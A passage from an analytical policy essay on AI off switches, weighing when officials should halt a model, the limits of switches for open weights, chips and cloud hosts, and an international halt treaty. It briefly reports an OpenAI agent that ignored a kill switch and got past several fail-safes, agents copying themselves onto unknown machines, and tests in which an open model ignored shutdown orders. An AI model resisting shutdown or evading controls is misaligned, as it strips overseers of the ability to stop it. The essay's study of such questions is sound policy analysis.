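The table shows how the threshold changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | C | L | Halt if the probability exceeds |
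|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $50 million | $950 million | 5% |
| Attackers could do nine-tenths of the harm with other models | $50 million | $95 million | 34% |
| Hospitals and power companies depend on the model | $950 million | $950 million | 50% |
| A review ends a needless halt after 3 days instead of 18 | $8.3 million | $950 million | 0.9% |

The rule also helps explain why it matters who decides. If a developer bears all of C, expects to bear only a tenth of L and considers only its own losses, it will wait until the probability reaches 34 per cent. A minister who fears the blame for all of L but bears only a tenth of C will halt at about 0.5 per cent. The developer would act too late and the minister too early, though a minister close to the industry might also act too late.

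### Dependence on systems that may be halted

C rises as people come to depend on a model. If a hospital uses one to sort emergency patients, a needless halt could delay treatment and lead to deaths. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) notes that power grids and financial systems are highly interconnected. A failure in one company could therefore spread to others. At the 50 per cent threshold in the table, an official would have to leave a model running even if there were a 40 per cent chance that it was dangerous. Like some banks that became too big to fail, a model that many essential services rely on could become too important to stop.

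Halting a model can also expose people to other dangers. Mythos 5's users were defending computer systems, and they lost access to it while attackers kept whatever tools they had.

The CyberScoop op-ed *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that mandatory off switches would threaten critical infrastructure. The Clipper chip was a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. The comparison is imperfect because the AI Kill Switch Act would give officials no direct access to a company's servers. Still, the worry about infrastructure is reasonable whoever operates the switch.

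Customers can lower C by preparing a substitute. In June they could switch to another Claude model or to a competitor's, if their software allowed it. Some may not have known they needed to switch, because software that automatically adopts the newest model can start to depend on it without anyone deciding this. Legion told the court that losing Fable 5 was eroding its viability as a business. Health and energy regulators could require essential services to show that they can keep working for a set period if they lose any one model. That is the kind of use-based rule Etzioni favours, and it would make an off switch safer to use.

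### Safeguards

Rasser, a former AI executive who now works at a technology policy think tank, proposes a new agency that would match its remedies to the risk. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring, while a moderate risk could justify limiting who has access. Emergency orders would be for acute threats to national security.

Suppose the officials in the example also have a milder option, restricting one capability, which costs $5 million if it proves needless and prevents 80 per cent of the harm if the danger is real. With the starting figures for a full halt, the restriction is the best choice when the probability of danger is between about 0.7 and 19 per cent. Officials would need a full halt only above that range. In June they might have let Anthropic keep Fable 5 running while it built the new classifier, though the jailbreak would have kept working until then.

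A fast appeal shortens needless shutdowns. Rasser wants an emergency review within 72 hours, followed by a temporary order, independent validation and a written decision within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline. The last row of the table suggests that a quick review also makes it more reasonable to act on weak evidence, because a mistaken shutdown does less harm.

Finding reviewers would be difficult. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, has roughly 30 staff. Rasser replies that reviewers would only have to check one specific claim about a model they had already tested. That seems feasible for a jailbreak but harder for an escaped agent. An order that lapsed because of a backlog could release a dangerous system, so a court should probably be able to grant a short extension.

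Publishing the reasons for a shutdown would make political misuse easier to detect. The June letter didn't describe the security concern in any detail, and the public saw the letter only because Bloomberg obtained a copy. Officials may have to keep a working jailbreak secret, but they can still publish the type of danger, the evidence they relied on and the reason a milder measure wouldn't be enough.

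Drills would test how customers cope with a shutdown as well as whether the switch works. A developer could turn off a model for an hour, after announcing it, so that hospitals and banks could find out what stops working. This would also give officials a better estimate of C before an emergency. A drill in cutting off only some users would have shown Anthropic, before 12 June, that it couldn't separate foreign nationals from everyone else.

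## Whether every AI system can have an off switch

Etzioni wrote that "any A.I." must have an off switch. In one sense nearly every AI system already has one, because someone who runs a model on a laptop can close the program or shut down the laptop. That is enough if the person running the model wants it to stop, but somebody else has to be able to stop it if that person is a criminal, or if an agent has copied itself onto machines whose owners don't know it is there.

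A hosted model is fairly easy to switch off because it runs on servers that its developer owns or rents. A legal guide on Mondaq explains that a company can disconnect a customer from the data centre or shut down the whole centre. Even a hosted system may not stop at the first attempt. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, one OpenAI agent didn't respond to a "kill switch" and got past several fail-safes before staff, who had access to the machine, stopped it by hand.

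Nobody can directly shut down a copy of an AI system on a stranger's computer. A remote off switch works only if the computer is connected and the user hasn't disabled the switch. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks, and that people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down.

### Published weights and SB 1047

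A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over the copies. It could supply software that checks for permission before each run, but a user could load the weights into software without the check. Similarly, the WannaCry worm largely stopped spreading in May 2017 when a researcher registered a web address that its code checked before running, but within days researchers had found a version without the check.

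Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that SB 1047, the vetoed California bill that would have required a shutdown capability, would harm open-source developers. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) wrote that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody else might delete. She also feared the bill would harm universities, where students learn by studying open-weight models. She accepted that academic models fell below the bill's threshold, but she wanted more public investment in AI, which could push them above it.

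The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI, pointed out in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that developers lose control of a model once others download it. It complained that the bill didn't explain how a shutdown could work after that. The law professor Mark Lemley said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that companies could not realistically track changes to open code and ensure that an off switch still worked.

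Li feared a switch that could shut down every copy of a model, while the AI Alliance doubted that anyone could build one. Either way, a duty to halt every copy would have badly damaged open release of the largest models. A working switch would have let developers shut down any user's copy at will, and if no such switch could be built, developers could have obeyed the law only by keeping their weights private.

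Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, replied to Li in an open letter that, as he understood it, the latest version of the bill exempted open models once they had left the original developer's control. He was right about the version the legislature passed, which required developers to halt only the copies they controlled. Marcus also wrote that many of the requirements applied only to training runs costing at least $100 million, which small companies can't afford.

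This answers Li's objection to the off switch, but it leaves the downloaded copies running. A developer could have published a dangerous model, turned off its own servers in an emergency and met its shutdown duty while thousands of copies ran elsewhere.

How much this gap matters depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. When the AI Alliance wrote its statement in 2024, nobody had openly released a model trained with 10^26 operations. By 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan considered open models only months behind the frontier. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. Halting a dangerous hosted model may therefore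 help for only months, until an open model can do the same things.

Open models may also be less likely to stop when ordered to. In the *ShutdownMod* tests, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 ignored verifiable orders more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Anyone with the weights can retrain a model to ignore such orders.

### Switches built into chips

Governments could try to reach the remaining copies through the chips, the companies that rent out computing power, or an international authority. The table shows who could halt a copy in each place.

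| Where the copy runs | Developer | Cloud company | Chip switch | International authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | Yes | Only if it owns the servers | Only on chips built for it | Yes |
| Servers that somebody else rents | No | Yes | Only on chips built for it | Yes |
| A company's own servers | No | No | Only on chips built for it | Yes, if inspectors know about them |
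| A laptop or phone | No | No | Probably not | Probably not |

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security proposed a switch that would stop chips by withholding their authorisation to run. Such a switch would affect everyone who used the chips, whatever they used them for.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, publicly rejected built-in kill switches in August 2025. China's regulator had recently summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., responded with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which calls such switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because they create a single point of failure. Nvidia's processors are in MRI machines, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. The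 post cites the fundamental flaws that researchers found in the Clipper chip. It also rejects a comparison with the remote-wipe feature on phones, because that feature is optional and the owner controls it.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers, but its argument about a single point of failure is a good one. Its objection to secret controls is weaker, since a law could require manufacturers to tell every buyer about the switch. Lawmakers could also limit the requirement to data-centre chips and exempt hospital scanners.

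Some members of Congress have proposed tracking where chips are instead. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, calls for checks on the location of American chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In one method, a server sends the chip a message, the chip returns a reply that proves its identity, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Researchers at CSET concluded that the most effective system would probably combine such checks with a few physical inspections.

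The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says these location checks are not a kill switch. They show roughly where a chip is but not what it is computing. They couldn't halt a model, although a list of chip locations would help a government that wanted to halt one. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that the hardware is modular and mobile by design. It recommends vetting customers and monitoring resellers and cloud companies more closely.

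An off switch in new chips would not affect the millions already in use. Updating the older chips' firmware, the software built into them, might add some controls, but Scher and colleagues point out that owners could refuse the update. Officials would also have to know which chips were running the dangerous model. Otherwise, they could stop it only by also turning off many chips doing harmless work.

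### Duties on cloud companies

Running a large open model takes expensive chips, which many users rent. A duty on cloud companies, like the one in SB 1047, could therefore cover many copies of such models without any new hardware.

In Britain, an MP proposed a similar power in 2026 as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Mondaq, the amendment would let the government order the shutdown of an AI system or the data centre running it. The government would need reasonable grounds to believe that the technology was compromised and likely to endanger lives or disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale.

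A provider would first have to know who its customers were. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests "know your customer" rules, like those for banks, to prepare for an AI that escapes from its developer. The provider would also have to find out which customer was running the dangerous model, which is harder. If it inspects customers' work closely enough to recognise a model, it may see their confidential data. If it doesn't look, it has to rely on reports from victims or shut down more customers than necessary. Start-ups and universities would bear much of this burden because they often can't afford their own servers.

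Criminals could avoid these rules by using their own computers, hacking someone else's or renting from a provider in a country without such a law. Anthropic has said that a self-replicating AI worm could spread without data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. Computer viruses, Etzioni's example of dangerous autonomy, rarely have an off switch, and people usually deal with them by cleaning and repairing the infected machines.

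### An international capacity to halt development

Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) use "off switch" for something much larger, the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let a legitimate authority halt all dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, possibly for decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) distinguishes this capacity from a "halt", which is the decision to use it. MIRI's Malo Bourgon told a Canadian parliamentary committee that having an off switch wouldn't mean shutting down all AI development, according to openparliament.ca.

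MIRI wants a halt because it thinks superintelligence will probably cause human extinction if companies build it soon. It also argues that people who disagree should still want the ability to stop, and calls this uncontroversial. That seems too optimistic, because a government has to do a good deal of surveillance just to have that ability.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. It would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model trained with roughly 4 × 10^24 operations. Intelligence agencies and police would help to find existing chips. Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside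 a monitored site. The coalition could impose sanctions on a country that broke the rules and, if necessary, disrupt its AI projects.

The treaty would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues call this "normally a bad idea" but think the treaty would fail without it. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in under three years one H100 could do what takes 16 today, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. To prevent this, governments would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

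Unlike the Sanders–Casar bills, the treaty would bind China from the start, which addresses Etzioni's worry about falling behind. But a country might refuse to join, or a member might run a secret project. Developers might also find methods that depend less on large training runs. The treaty's proponents concede that governments don't yet have the political will for it and that some of its powers could help an authoritarian state. They reply that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more, but this is much less convincing to someone who doubts that superintelligence is close.

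Even this treaty wouldn't turn off models that people have already downloaded. It would mainly prevent new training and let people keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues warn that if developers had already trained a model that was dangerous to run, governments would need more invasive controls on inference. Barnett and Scher ask how far models can spread before an off switch becomes infeasible, and how governments could prevent the release of the riskiest weights. So MIRI's off switch also depends on keeping some weights private.

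### Whether the two halves conflict

These difficulties suggest that Etzioni's two demands are inconsistent. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every AI system must have an off switch that works even if the person running the system doesn't want to use it.
2. Nobody can guarantee such a switch for published weights, and a model in training needs one before it has any users.
3. The law must therefore govern how developers build models and whether they may publish the weights.
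4. Such a law would regulate AI research, which Etzioni wanted governments to leave alone.

The conclusion is hard to avoid for models in training, because a duty to be able to halt a training run is plainly a development rule. It is less obvious for publishing weights online. Publishing is a form of release, so a ban on it applies at the point where development rules end. But it can also be part of research, since other scientists need the weights to check the results or build on them. A ban would restrict their work whether or not lawyers classed it as a development rule.

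#### Limiting the duty to hosted systems

Etzioni's defenders could drop the word "any" and require companies to have an off switch only for the models they host. Courts would deal with people who misused downloaded copies. Etzioni's rule on responsibility in *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?* would apply to those copies, as long as the authorities could find whoever was running them.

The AI Kill Switch Act takes roughly this approach by covering companies that operate large systems and offer them to others. This imposes little burden and does not restrict the open release of models. But it also gives developers an incentive to publish their weights and host nothing, which would exempt them from the requirement even though their models would be harder to stop.

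#### Treating the off switch as a product-safety rule

Another option is to require the off switch only at release. A laboratory could then train whatever it liked but couldn't sell a model that it had no way to stop, just as carmakers must fit brakes to the cars they sell but can test an engine on a bench without any. For hosted products, this would remove most of the conflict with Etzioni's wish to leave research alone.

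The rule would amount to a ban on publishing open weights, because no downloadable model could pass. Regulators could limit the ban to models that had shown dangerous capabilities in tests. But some customers want a model that nobody else can switch off. When a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, foreign users lost them as well. According to Mondaq, hosting a model in Britain wouldn't protect British users, because the company could still shut it down remotely. A hospital that runs a downloaded model avoids this risk. Ng argued in *Keep Open Source Free!* that slowing the spread of AI software would make it harder for other countries to catch up with the United States.

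Like any rule that begins at release, this one would also have missed the attack on Hugging Face.

#### Accepting a narrow exception for research

The last option is to admit the conflict and allow the off switch as the one exception to the rule against regulating research. Etzioni may have meant it as an exception from the start. In The Community Voice's reprint of his op-ed, the words "beyond that" separate the off switch from his call to regulate AI's tangible impact.

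Under this exception, a laboratory would have to be able to halt any model it was training, testing or using internally, but it could still choose what to study. OpenAI has already built such a switch for its own research, so the cost is probably manageable for a large developer. A university with a small model on one server could comply by making sure someone could turn the server off.

This exception works best with the duty on hosted systems. A company would then have to be able to stop every copy it runs, from the first training run onwards. The duty would have covered OpenAI's agents in July, though OpenAI would still have needed to notice what they were doing.

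The duty would not cover downloaded copies, so it falls short of requiring an off switch on "any A.I.". A narrow exception can't extend the duty to those copies. To cover them, governments would have to stop developers from publishing some weights, and perhaps also adopt the controls on chips and research in MIRI's treaty. They would then be regulating AI research much more heavily than Etzioni wanted.
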